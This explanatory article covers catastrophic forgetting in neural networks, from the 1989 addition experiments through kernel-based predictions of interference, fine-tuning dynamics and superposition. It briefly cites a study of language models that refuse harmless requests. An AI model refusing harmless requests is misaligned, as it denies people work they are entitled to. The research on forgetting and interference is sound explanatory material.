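# Catastrophic forgetting: how training a neural network on one thing changes behaviour the training never used

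## What catastrophic forgetting is, and what it means for a behaviour to go unused

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when it is trained on new data that leaves out the old data. Psychologists who used neural networks as models of memory described it at the end of the 1980s and called it catastrophic interference, which still means the same thing. It matters to anyone who wants to change a finished network, because the usual way to do that is to train it further.

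If a programmer rewrites the function that sorts lists in a software library, a program that converts dates and never calls that function, directly or through another function, will behave as before. The programmer can usually confirm this by reading the code. But an engineer who trains a neural network to sort better may find that it now gets dates wrong, and can't tell beforehand by reading the network's weights. Some researchers want networks in which, as in the library, a change to one part doesn't affect behaviour that never uses it. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) compares such designs to programming. Unlike a standard network, they have modules that specialise in subproblems and combine to solve larger ones. A new task changes only the modules it uses, which prevents "catastrophic forgetting of any unused component".

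A neural network turns numbers that encode an input, such as a picture, a sentence or an arithmetic problem, into numbers that encode an answer. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Most parameters are weights on the connections between one layer's units and the next. Units between the input and output are called hidden units. Everything the network can do depends on its parameters, and it keeps no separate record of the examples it learned from.

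Training sets a network's parameters. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the wanted answer and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong. It then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. These rates of change together form the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for example after example. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, set out backpropagation, the method that made this practical for networks with hidden units. They also remarked that the simplest networks, which have no hidden units, essentially map similar inputs to similar outputs. Because of this tendency, a change to the parameters that fixes the answer to one input also shifts the answers to similar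 inputs, including ones the network has never been shown. This is a large part of why networks are useful, but it is also where catastrophic forgetting starts.

An engineer can train a network on two bodies of data concurrently or sequentially. Concurrent training mixes examples of both from the start. Sequential training uses the first body until the network has mastered it, then the second alone.

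### The founding experiments

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a small neural network, then usually called a "connectionist" network, to add. They first trained it on the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9. Once it got these right, they moved on to the 17 "twos" facts, 2+1 through 2+9 and 1+2 through 9+2, and tested the ones again after each pass through the twos.

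Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe the network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, so each sum used all 2,600 connection weights. Three neighbouring input units stood for each digit, and consecutive digits shared two of the three. As a result, 1+3 and 2+3 shared all but one of their active input units but had different answers. Learning the ones took about 35 passes. One pass through the twos then cut the score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second cut it to 30%. After about fifteen passes, the network could not answer any of the ones.

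The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if the output pattern was closer to the right number than to any other possible answer, so a blurred but recognisable 4 would have passed.

The network was large enough to hold both sets, because the same network learned the addition facts for all the digits from one to nine when McCloskey and Cohen mixed the problems together. Some settings of the weights therefore answer both the ones and the twos correctly, and gradient descent can find them when both sets contribute to the loss. During the second phase only the twos contributed, so the updates moved the weights towards a setting that gets the twos right, without favouring settings that also get the ones right.

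Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with no overlap between the two sets of problems. In the original, both sets included 2+1 and 1+2, so the second phase still rehearsed two of the 17 ones facts, though performance fell at first even on those two. The replication used 16 problems in each set and averaged over five runs instead of two. The average number of correct answers on the ones problems fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five passes.

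Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied the problem in recognition tests, where people study items one after another and later judge which of the items in front of them they have seen before. Ratcliff modelled this with networks that learn to reproduce their input at their output. Both small and large networks quickly forgot well-learned items once they started learning new ones, and a single learning trial on new material did significant damage. Items learned in groups were retained better than items learned singly, but much was still lost, and extra hidden units did not help.

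Ratcliff also found, in a result that has had less attention, that the networks' ability to distinguish studied items from new ones fell or fluctuated as learning went on, whereas people get better at this with more study. This ability can fall because the network reproduces studied items less well or because it reproduces new items better. The second is possible because training also changes a network's response to inputs that were never in any training set.

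### How people compare

These results looked catastrophic, at least to psychologists, in comparison with human memory. New learning disturbs old learning in people too, which psychologists call retroactive interference. Barnes and Underwood had measured this effect in 1959. They gave their subjects a list of nonsense syllables paired with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance), and then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Memory for the first list faded gradually, and subjects could still recall more than half of it once their learning of the second list had levelled off.

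McCloskey and Cohen put a network through the same procedure. Each input combined a syllable with a context pattern that indicated which list the answer should come from, so the two lists did not contradict each other. The network learned both lists easily when trained on them together. When trained on them in sequence, it lost practically the whole first list before it got a single item on the second list right, and its outputs for the first list came to resemble the second-list answers. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units, the step size and the target values for the output units, adding extra practice on the first list, and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes reduced the interference to anything like the human level.

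Brashers-Krug et al., in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, found that people learning movement tasks show evidence of catastrophic interference under some conditions and appear immune to it under others. So it is too strong to say that networks forget catastrophically and people do not, even if that holds for word lists.

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the forgetting was so severe largely because of the rigid training schedule, a solid block of ones followed by a solid block of twos, which is unlike how children learn arithmetic. They also found that the network relearned the ones unusually fast, so it must have retained something of them. Their point about the schedule seems fair for children but is less reassuring for engineers, because fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network, usually for a narrower purpose) often uses a solid block of new data.

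### Interference and unused behaviour

Forgetting is a loss of performance on something the network used to do well. It is one kind of interference, which is any change in a network's output on one input caused by an update computed from another input. Interference can harm or help. Hetherington and Seidenberg give the example of a network that learns to pronounce English words. After it has learned GAVE, training on HAVE may shift the weights so that it mispronounces GAVE. Training on SAVE would presumably reinforce the correct pronunciation. Both effects are interference, although in everyday speech only the first would be called that. When later learning improves performance on an earlier task, researchers call this backward transfer, and Mendez and Eaton count it among the things a good continual learner should achieve.

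An unused behaviour is one that no example in the current training data calls for or scores. A behaviour can therefore be used in one phase of training and unused in the next. In the addition experiment, the ones facts were in use throughout the first phase, and in Hetherington and Seidenberg's version all 16 of them went unused in the second. An unused behaviour need not have been taught deliberately. If an engineer fine-tunes a language model only on medical questions, the way it writes a limerick is unused during that run, and so is the way it responds to a request for help with a burglary. Interference that affects an unused behaviour could be called "non-use coupling" as a description, but papers on the subject use the term "interference".

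It is tempting to slide from "the new data do not use this behaviour" to "the new data do not use the parameters behind it". These are separate claims. A parameter goes unused, for a given set of examples, if its gradient is zero on every one of them, which means that a very small shift in it would leave the loss as it is. In the addition network the ones facts went unused while the weights that produced them were busy with the twos. An unused behaviour can change in at least four ways:

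- A parameter serves both behaviours, so an update that improves the new one alters the old one too.
- Training pushes an output down because the example called for a different one, as happens wherever the probabilities of the possible answers have to sum to one.
- The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, moves a parameter whose gradient is zero, for example because it carries over part of the movement from earlier steps.
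- A part of the network that training left untouched receives altered input from a part that changed, and so produces a different result.

The last two are the reason for distinguishing behaviours from parameters. An unused parameter can change, and a behaviour can change even when the parameters most closely tied to it have not. Only the last of the four has an obvious counterpart in a program library, where editing a function can change how a program that calls it behaves, even though the program's own text is the same. A programmer can find the affected programs by searching for calls to the function. In a standard network, a layer takes input from every unit in the layer below, so the same search would return nearly everything.

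This also limits the protection Mendez and Eaton's modules provide. Leaving an unused component alone preserves that component, but performance on a task that combines it with a shared component can still improve or worsen if the new training updated the shared one.

### Why the change is silent

During the second phase of the addition experiment, the loss on the twos fell much as it should, so training looked healthy by that measure. McCloskey and Cohen saw the collapse on the ones only because they kept testing the network on them. Hetherington and Seidenberg also kept testing the ones, and made sure the network did not learn during the tests.

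The loss is an average over the examples in the training data, so when those are all twos, an error on 1+3 adds nothing to it. Two networks that give identical answers to the twos have identical losses, even if the first still answers the ones correctly and the second has lost them entirely. The gradient is computed from the loss, so it doesn't reflect errors on the ones either, and the updates do nothing to correct them. Engineers commonly hold back some examples to check a network's progress, but if these come from the same source as the training data, they are all twos as well. Detecting a change in an unused behaviour takes a separate test of that behaviour, which somebody has to think of beforehand. This is easy for a network that does 32 sums, but harder for a large language model, which has more behaviours than anyone has listed.

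The silence may partly explain why the problem took years to attract notice. McCloskey and Cohen observed that people who worked with such networks already knew that new learning disturbs old learning, but tended to describe the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid.

### Stability and plasticity

Stability means keeping old behaviour, and plasticity means being able to learn new behaviour. The two often conflict. Before the experiments on addition, theorists of memory had already asked how a system can be sensitive to new input without letting it destroy what the system has stored. A lookup table, which stores each question beside its answer, is completely stable because adding an entry changes no other entry, but it cannot answer a question it does not contain. A network with shared weights can generalise, but it is less stable. Freezing every weight would prevent both forgetting and learning,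 and taking smaller training steps slows both.

Mendez and Eaton point out that a learner that avoids forgetting often does better on new tasks too, because it retains general knowledge it can use on them. They also say that some old knowledge should be forgotten. If a service robot has worked for years in a one-floor apartment and then moves to a much larger two-floor house, a perfect memory of how to get around the apartment may eventually be a hindrance. The robot's owner would want to choose what it forgets, but training it only on the new house doesn't allow that.

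## How one training step changes outputs on other inputs

An engineer can estimate in advance how much a training step on one input will change a network's output on another. To do this, they need to know how sensitive both outputs are to each parameter, and the network's error on the training input. They don't need the correct answer for the other input, because the training step doesn't use it.

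### The first-order rule

Take a network with a single number as its output. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and f(x) for the output on input x. For a training example whose wanted answer is y, a common loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². Let g(x) be the output gradient at x, the list of rates at which f(x) changes as each parameter moves. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the loss is the error multiplied by the output gradient, and gradient descent steps against it:

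Δθ = −η (f(x) − y) g(x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Any other input x′ has an output that depends on the same parameters, at its own rates g(x′). If the step is small, f(x′) changes by roughly each parameter's movement times the rate at which f(x′) responds to it, added up over all the parameters. Substituting the step from above gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) (f(x) − y), where K(x′, x) = g(x′) · g(x)

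The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. K is the neural tangent kernel, or kernel for short. The outputs on x and x′ move in the same direction when K is positive and in opposite directions when it is negative. K(x, x) is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. A small enough step on x therefore moves f(x) towards its target or leaves it unchanged.

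The rule is approximate because the rates g(x′) change as the parameters move. The error shrinks with the square of the learning rate η, so halving η halves the predicted change and cuts the error to about a quarter.

### Three outputs on two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and three outputs that depend on them. An engineer trains only the output f_A, towards a target of 1.3, with a learning rate of 0.2. f_A starts at 0.3, so the error is −1, and the step adds 0.2 × 1 × (1, 1) to the parameters, raising each by 0.2.

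| Output | Formula | Output gradient | Kernel with f_A | Start | After one step | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_A | a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| f_B | a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| f_C | 1 − b | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The step raises f_A by 0.4, raises f_B by 0.2 and lowers f_C by 0.2. These changes are proportional to the kernel values, which are 2, 1 and −1. The loss does not include B or C. Each further step removes 40% of the remaining error on A, and training ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.6.

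Training on A has made the output for B wrong if the correct answer was 0.2, but has corrected it, without any training on B, if the correct answer was 0.7.

Gradient descent ended at the nearest setting that gets A right, which changes both parameters. Leaving a alone and raising b to 1.1 would also have got A right, without changing the output on B, but the output on C would have dropped further, to −0.1. No setting gets A right and keeps both B and C unchanged, because f_A always equals f_B + 1 − f_C. Larger networks usually have more freedom to fit a new example without changing other outputs. The addition network had that freedom but still forgot the ones facts.

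### When the coupling is zero

To first order, training on x does not change f(x′) when K(x′, x) is zero. This happens if the two outputs depend on different parameters, because every product in the sum then contains a zero. A lookup table is the extreme case. It has one parameter per input, so plain gradient descent on one entry never changes another, even over many steps.

Two outputs can also share every parameter and have a kernel of zero. In the example, an output f_D = a − b would have gradient (1, −1), whose inner product with A's gradient (1, 1) is zero. The step raises a and b equally, so f_D stays at 0.1. Shared parameters therefore make this kind of interference possible but not inevitable. The cancellation depends on plain gradient descent. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, can raise a more than b and so change f_D.

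The gradients of A and D stay orthogonal throughout training only because both formulas are linear, which keeps their gradients constant. In a real network, gradients depend on the current parameters, and two that are orthogonal now may not be after the next step. For example, let f_E = (a − 0.2)², with a = 0.2 at the start. The gradient of f_E is then zero, so the rule predicts no change, but the step takes a to 0.4 and f_E to 0.04. Halving the learning rate reduces f_E after this step to 0.01, but doesn't reduce its final value of 0.25, because training on A ends at a = 0.7 with either learning rate.

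Many networks use hidden units that output zero below a threshold, which can make the change in outputs on other inputs more abrupt. A unit that is off for x′ contributes nothing to the kernel between x′ and any other input. But an update made for another input can push the unit over its threshold for x′, and its weights then affect the output for x′.

Real training updates sometimes leave the range where the first-order rule works. Wang (2026), in *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks*, took updates that had occurred in training and applied them to the same network at several fractions of their full size. Some outputs responded in near proportion. Others levelled off, turned back, or ended up moving opposite to their initial direction. The first-order rule cannot produce a change of direction. Wang counted responses as nonlinear in 32% of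 cases for an image classifier, 19% for an image generator and 36% for a classifier that routes each input to a few of its parts. The percentages deserve little weight because this is a single author's preprint and Wang chose the thresholds, but one would expect this range of behaviour from the mathematics.

### Three factors for a network that outputs probabilities

Classifiers and language models usually compute one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the first-order rule to this case in order to study how fine-tuning on one response changes a language model's other responses. If the network trains on input x with correct answer y, the logarithms of its probabilities on another input x′ change by

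Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The three factors come from applying the chain rule repeatedly. They are easiest to read from right to left, because the update starts at the rightmost one.

G is the prediction gap. With the usual loss for classification (cross-entropy), it is the list of predicted probabilities on x, with 1 subtracted from the correct answer's probability. If the network gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct, then G is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). The minus sign in the formula reverses these signs, so the training step raises the correct answer's logit and lowers the other two. As the network gets x right with more confidence, G shrinks towards zero, until training on x has almost no effect on any output.

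K measures how similar x and x′ are, as defined by the network's gradients. It is now a matrix with a row and a column for each possible answer, because a training step that changes one logit at x can also change a different logit at x′. Each entry is still an inner product of two output gradients, one taken at x and the other at x′.

A accounts for normalisation. Because probabilities must sum to one, they depend only on the differences between logits. A therefore takes each logit's change and subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities on x′. If every logit rises equally, this cancels the change completely. Suppose instead that K and G together raise only one answer's logit at x′ by 0.1. If that answer already had a probability of 0.9, its log-probability rises by only 0.01 and those of all the other answers fall by 0.09. If it had a probability of 0.05, its log-probability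 rises by 0.095 and the others fall by only 0.005.

As before, the formula leaves out terms of order η². Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, argues that these terms are safe to ignore over one or a few small steps, since G can't be large and engineers commonly cap the size of gradients, but accepts that they can matter over a long run. Language models are harder to analyse because a response is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own set of logits. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this problem by applying the formula only to the first token of the response.

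Ren demonstrates the factors on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network takes a single training step on an image of a 4, with a large learning rate to make the effects easy to see. The step raises the probability of "4" on that image, and also on an image of a 9, where the probability of "9" does not rise. The output on an image of a 0 hardly changes. A handwritten 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, and in this case the network's kernel also measures the 4 as more similar to the 9.

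Ren also tracked the kernel over about 1,000 passes of training. The first 30 or so were unsettled. After that, the kernel's overall size still changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. The coupling was strong between 4 and 9 and between 5 and 8, but weak between 6 and 7 and between 2 and 5. Because the ranking is fairly stable, the effects of repeated steps tend to add up instead of averaging out. Ren found that when the network was shown one digit of a strongly coupled pair, it gave increased probability to the other. This effect faded near the end of training, presumably because the training data also included 9s, which produced their own corrections. Further training on 4s alone would not provide those corrections.

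### Why the same coupling produces generalisation

An update on one image of a 4 is useful mainly because it also raises the probability of "4" on other images of 4s, including images the network receives only after training. This effect is called generalisation, and it is determined by the same kernel as the unwanted rise in the probability of "4" on the image of a 9.

In another of Ren's experiments, interference from other examples temporarily gave a network better answers for mislabelled points than their own labels did. The data were artificial points in three overlapping clusters, one per class, and a few points sat close to one cluster but had another's label. Ren trained a small network on all the points and tracked its predictions for individual ones. The prediction for a mislabelled point first moved towards the class of the surrounding cluster, and only later towards the label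 it had been given. Early in training, the gap between prediction and label was about as large for the mislabelled point as for each of its neighbours, so the neighbours had more influence together because there were more of them. Once the network had learned the neighbours' labels, their gaps shrank and the point's own label had the stronger influence.

The kernel can be large between inputs that should have different answers, because it depends on how the network processes its inputs. Before training on a new task, it can't reflect which answers the new data will attach to them. For example, HAVE looks as much like GAVE as SAVE does, but is pronounced with a different vowel. Training can later make the network represent such inputs more differently, which also changes the kernel.

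### From one step to a whole new task

Training on a new task takes many steps and uses many examples, and training on each example also changes the outputs on the others. If the output gradients stay fixed throughout, we can still calculate the final outputs on the old inputs.

Stack the errors on all the new examples, measured before training on them begins, into one list r. Let K_new,new be the table of kernel values between every pair of new examples, and K_old,new the table between old inputs and new ones. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the new examples' output gradients to the parameters, so the total movement is a sum of those gradients with some list of coefficients c. This movement changes the new outputs by K_new,new c. Training is finished when the change cancels the errors, so K_new,new c = −r, which gives c = −K_new,new⁻¹ r. The same movement changes the old outputs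 by K_old,new c, and therefore

Δf_old = −K_old,new K_new,new⁻¹ r

Adding a penalty of strength λ on moving the parameters changes the inverse to (K_new,new + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only how fast training reaches its end point. The inverse accounts for the new examples' effects on one another. If two of them are nearly identical, correcting one mostly corrects the other, so the same correction shouldn't be counted twice. In the two-parameter example, with A as the new task and B as the old, the formula gives −1 × ½ × (−1) = 0.5, which matches the rise in f_B from 0.2 to 0.7.

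Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derived a version of this for a series of tasks. They show that drift on an old task depends on how strongly its outputs respond to parameter changes, how much the old and new tasks' gradient directions overlap, and what errors remain to be learned. A large overlap makes large forgetting possible, but only if there are errors left to learn. If the network already gets the new task right, its outputs on the old task don't change. A later task can also, by chance, undo the drift from an earlier one. In a test on 15 tasks made of rotated digits, accuracy on the first task fell less where the overlap was smaller.

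Their measure of forgetting is the squared change in the old outputs. It counts an improvement the same as a decline in performance, so it measures interference rather than forgetting.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, an ICML workshop paper, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) use the formula to predict, before any training on the new task, how every old output will change. They tested it on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, which divide a set of digits and a set of small photographs into five tasks each. On both, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was above 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

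That agreement is impressive, but it concerns only direction, so a prediction half the right size would score just as well. To test size, Hidekel and Raviv use a cruder check that compares the overall magnitude of K_old,new with the forgetting that followed. The rank correlation across pairs of tasks was 0.88 on Split-MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. This check ignores the errors r, so the weak CIFAR-10 result doesn't directly contradict the formula. Hidekel and Raviv attribute that result to the CIFAR-10 network departing further from a fixed kernel, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with a cosine above 0.99 on the same data.

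The calculation also works only for the old inputs an engineer puts into it, so the engineer still has to think of the right ones beforehand.

### Most of the drift lies in a few patterns

The drift is a list of numbers, one for each output on each old input. Hidekel and Raviv asked whether these numbers change independently or together in a few patterns. They computed the eigenmodes of the kernel table among the old inputs. These are mutually perpendicular patterns of change, ordered by how easily a change in the parameters produces them. On Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, between one and six eigenmodes accounted for 50 to 90% of the forgetting, measured by squared size.

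The drift in old outputs is concentrated in a few eigenmodes largely because of the way a real task's errors line up with the kernel. The kernel might also concentrate any drift that passes through it, since a few of its eigenmodes are much larger than the rest in most networks. To separate the two effects, Hidekel and Raviv ran a test on Split-MNIST with 500 old outputs. They kept the kernel tables the same and replaced the real errors on the new task with random ones of equal total size. One eigenmode accounted for 50% of the real drift, and four accounted for 90%. With random errors, it took 52 eigenmodes to reach 50% and 217 to reach 90%.

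Random errors are a rather weak baseline, since no real task produces errors like them. When a classifier moves on to new digits, every new image calls for the same broad change of raising the new digits' scores and lowering the old ones', and this alone might account for much of the dominant pattern. That explanation fits another of Hidekel and Raviv's tests, in which a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 with no protection labelled every old image as one of the new digits. They also claim that forgetting is more concentrated than learning, but the evidence seems thin, because the changes on the new task needed 3.7 eigenmodes on average to reach 90%, slightly fewer than the forgetting did.

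If a few patterns account for most of the damage, a method could protect those and let the rest change, and Hidekel and Raviv build a penalty that does this. But the number of patterns worth protecting may not stay small in larger systems. In the simplest case they analyse, it grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, from roughly 10 to 50 patterns for ten answers to roughly 100 to 500 for a hundred. It could be much larger for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

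### Where the formula is exact

The formula assumes that output gradients stay fixed during training. This is exactly true in one common set-up, where an engineer freezes every layer of a trained network except the last (the head) and trains the head on the new task. The frozen layers turn each input x into a vector of features φ(x), and each output of the head is a weighted sum of those features. The gradient of an output with respect to one of its weights is therefore the matching feature, which doesn't change as the weights are trained. The kernel becomes φ(x′) · φ(x), the dot product of the two inputs' feature vectors.

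Even then, the result is exact only if training converges and uses squared error. Hidekel and Raviv checked it on a set of photographs in 100 classes, using three frozen networks. The cosine similarity fell short of 1 by less than 0.0001 on average for two of them and by 0.006 for the third, which they attribute to training that had not fully converged. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the prediction gap is a nonlinear function of the logits, so the closed form does not hold.

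### What changes in full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains every layer, so the features and output gradients change, and the kernel changes with them during the new task. Doan and colleagues assumed a constant kernel in their theory, then measured it and found that it stopped changing after the first task on split photographs but kept changing steadily on the digit tasks. Hidekel and Raviv found that, after four further tasks, the old task's main eigenmodes had rotated by an average of 26 degrees on Split-MNIST and 34 degrees on Split-CIFAR-10, with a few directions turning almost completely.

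In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) write the change in an old output as the same kind of sum, kernel times error over the new examples, but with a kernel that changes during training. The equation still holds, but nobody can evaluate it before training without knowing how the kernel will change. Their experiments vary how much the features change, from "lazy" training, in which they hardly change and the fixed-kernel theory is a good guide, to "rich" training, in which the network learns new features.

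When Graldi and colleagues trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 together, richer training gave lower error. When they trained on the classes in sequence, richer training helped up to about a tenth of the way along the scale, beyond which forgetting rose sharply and overall performance got worse. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only when it also made training lazier, which may help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether larger networks forget less. Graldi and colleagues also found that longer training and fairly large learning rates move the kernel further from where it began.

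The learning rate can affect forgetting in a way the fixed-kernel picture doesn't predict. In that picture, it changes how fast a model trains but not the solution it reaches, so two runs with the same loss on the new data should have lost about the same amount of performance on the old. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fully fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters each on conversations meant to teach helpful behaviour. At the same fine-tuning loss, the models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

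Rofin and colleagues traced the difference mostly to the beginning of fine-tuning. They moved the parameters gradually along each of the first 100 updates and measured the loss and the rotation along the way. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell more and more slowly. A long step therefore causes more rotation than several short ones would for the same reduction in loss on the new data.

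The same effect appeared in a toy model with 100 features, some needed only for the original task and some only for the new one. Each feature's weight was the product of two parameters, which is enough to make the kernel change during training. Large steps erased much of what the model had stored for features that the new task never used, while small steps fitted the new task just as well and erased less of it. In the language models, small steps reduced the loss of general ability, but all four models still lost some at every learning rate tested.

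## Overlapping internal representations

The size of the kernel between two inputs depends largely on how the network represents them internally. If they activate the same hidden units, an update for one changes weights that help produce the output for the other.

### Activation overlap and error overlap

For an input x, a weight matrix W in a network multiplies the activations a(x) from the layer below to produce the sums z = W a(x), one for each unit in the next layer. Let δ(x) be the list of rates at which the network's output changes with respect to each sum. Backpropagation computes δ(x) by working back from the output. Multiplying δ(x) by the error in the output gives the backpropagated error for that layer.

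The weight from unit j to unit i affects the output only through sum i, and moving it changes that sum in proportion to a_j. The output gradient for this weight is therefore δ_i a_j. W's share of the kernel is the product of these gradients at the two inputs, added up over all its weights:

K_W(x′, x) = Σ_i Σ_j δ_i(x′) a_j(x′) δ_i(x) a_j(x) = [a(x′) · a(x)] × [δ(x′) · δ(x)]

So a matrix couples two inputs by their activation overlap times their error overlap. The kernel for the whole network adds up these products over all its weight matrices. (Language models apply the same matrix at every token, so for them each matrix also needs a sum over pairs of token positions.)

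The simplest case is a network with two input numbers, one output and no hidden units, so that f(x) = w · x. δ is 1 for every input, so only the activation overlap matters. The input (1, 0) has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.6 with (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with (0, 1). Training on (1, 0) therefore moves the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 60% as much as the output on (1, 0), and doesn't move the output on (0, 1) at all. If both weights start at zero and the target is 1, training ends at w = (1, 0), where the three outputs are 1, 0.6 and 0.

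Error overlap matters once a network has hidden units. Suppose two tasks share a layer of four linear hidden units but have separate outputs. For the weights below that layer, δ is the list of weights from the hidden units to the task's own output. If one output uses only the first two hidden units and the other uses only the last two, the error overlap is zero, and training on one task does not change the other's output, even when their inputs are identical.

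In many networks, hidden units can't have negative activations, so the overlap between the hidden activations for two inputs is never negative. The error overlap then determines whether training on one input moves the output for the other in the same direction as its own output or in the opposite direction.

In McCloskey and Cohen's addition network, 1+3 and 2+3 had similar input codes, so their activation overlap at the bottom weight matrix was large.

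### French's sharpened activations

The psychologist Robert French argued in the early 1990s that catastrophic forgetting results largely from overlap between distributed representations. A representation is distributed if each input activates many hidden units and each unit responds to many inputs. French proposed "semi-distributed" representations, in which each input strongly activates only a few units, so most pairs of inputs share few active units.

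His method, activation sharpening, adds a step to ordinary training. For each input, the program finds the one or few most active hidden units and sets target activations slightly closer to 1 for those units and slightly closer to 0 for the rest. It then adjusts the weights into the hidden layer to bring the activations nearer to these targets.

For example, suppose two inputs produce the hidden activations (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.93. Moving the largest activation in each list halfway to 1, and the others halfway to 0, gives (0.9, 0.3, 0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1), which lowers their similarity to 0.57. French used smaller steps, but repeating them over training had the same kind of effect.

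Sharpening reduced forgetting considerably as long as the network did not have to learn too many patterns. This limit exists because a network with 50 hidden units, two of them active for each input, can represent at most 25 inputs without overlap.

The method also made networks worse at generalising to new examples and at telling inputs apart. The loss of generalisation seems hard to avoid if the method reduces overlap indiscriminately, because generalisation depends on that overlap. A network that gave every input its own hidden unit would work like a lookup table and couldn't generalise to new inputs.

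McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample of a subject with a lot of regular structure, then taught it more of the same subject. One explanation is that the network had already learned the regularities from the sample, so later examples produced only small errors and therefore small updates. Pre-training can also make the hidden representations overlap less.

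### Superposition

French's method works on individual units, but a network need not give each concept its own unit. Researchers who study the inside of trained networks often assume that a layer represents a feature, such as the colour yellow or a curved edge, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with m units can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

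Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, measure how much of a layer a feature has to itself. They write φ_i for the vector that gives feature i's direction and strength, and define its allocated capacity as

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

where the sum runs over all the features, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Three equally strong features spaced 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional layer have a capacity of 2/3 each.

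Superposition causes little interference in ordinary use if the features rarely occur together, because an input then seldom activates two overlapping directions at once. Sequential training can cause interference even if the features never occur together. If one input contains only feature i and another only feature j, their activation overlap in this layer is proportional to φ_i · φ_j, so training on one input can change the output on the other, even if the two features are unrelated.

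This shows that superposition can cause interference, but two papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on how much real forgetting it explains.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could measure the overlap directly. Each task used its own set of features. A fixed random network turned each combination of features into an input signal, and a second one assigned its label. The network they trained had to compress this signal into fewer numbers than a task had features. One set-up allowed nine numbers for 50 features, and another allowed five.

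Rarer features overlapped more, but they did not always lose more strength. The largest losses were in features that were both weak and heavily overlapped. For strong features, overlap made little difference or was slightly associated with gains.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Wasilewski and colleagues replayed old examples throughout training, so they did not observe forgetting without this protection. They measured how strongly each feature was represented but did not link that strength to accuracy. Their overlap measure also rises when other features get stronger, even if no direction changes. The curve they fitted to the losses varied between runs, though they report that the signs of its main terms were stable.

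Masip and colleagues began with a simpler model in which each feature has its own vector φ_i, which training adjusts directly, and each task has its own output weights. If a new task never activates an old feature, that feature's gradient is zero, however much φ_i overlaps with the vectors the new task uses. Superposition is harmless here because of how they built the model. The features enter the layer separately, so their activations don't overlap at the weights the tasks share. Overlap in the layer's output matters only for the weights above it, which are separate for each task. When Masip and colleagues added more shared linear layers, even tasks with separate features suffered some forgetting.

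The damage was much worse when each feature was active in every task but mattered to only one. The new task's gradient then acted on the old features, and preserving them did not help the new task.

Masip and colleagues also trained an image classifier, a Vision Transformer, on CIFAR-10 photographs in five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output head for each task. They followed the five most important features of each task using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that finds matching features in several versions of a model. Accuracy on old tasks fell and the features weakened, while overlap hardly changed.

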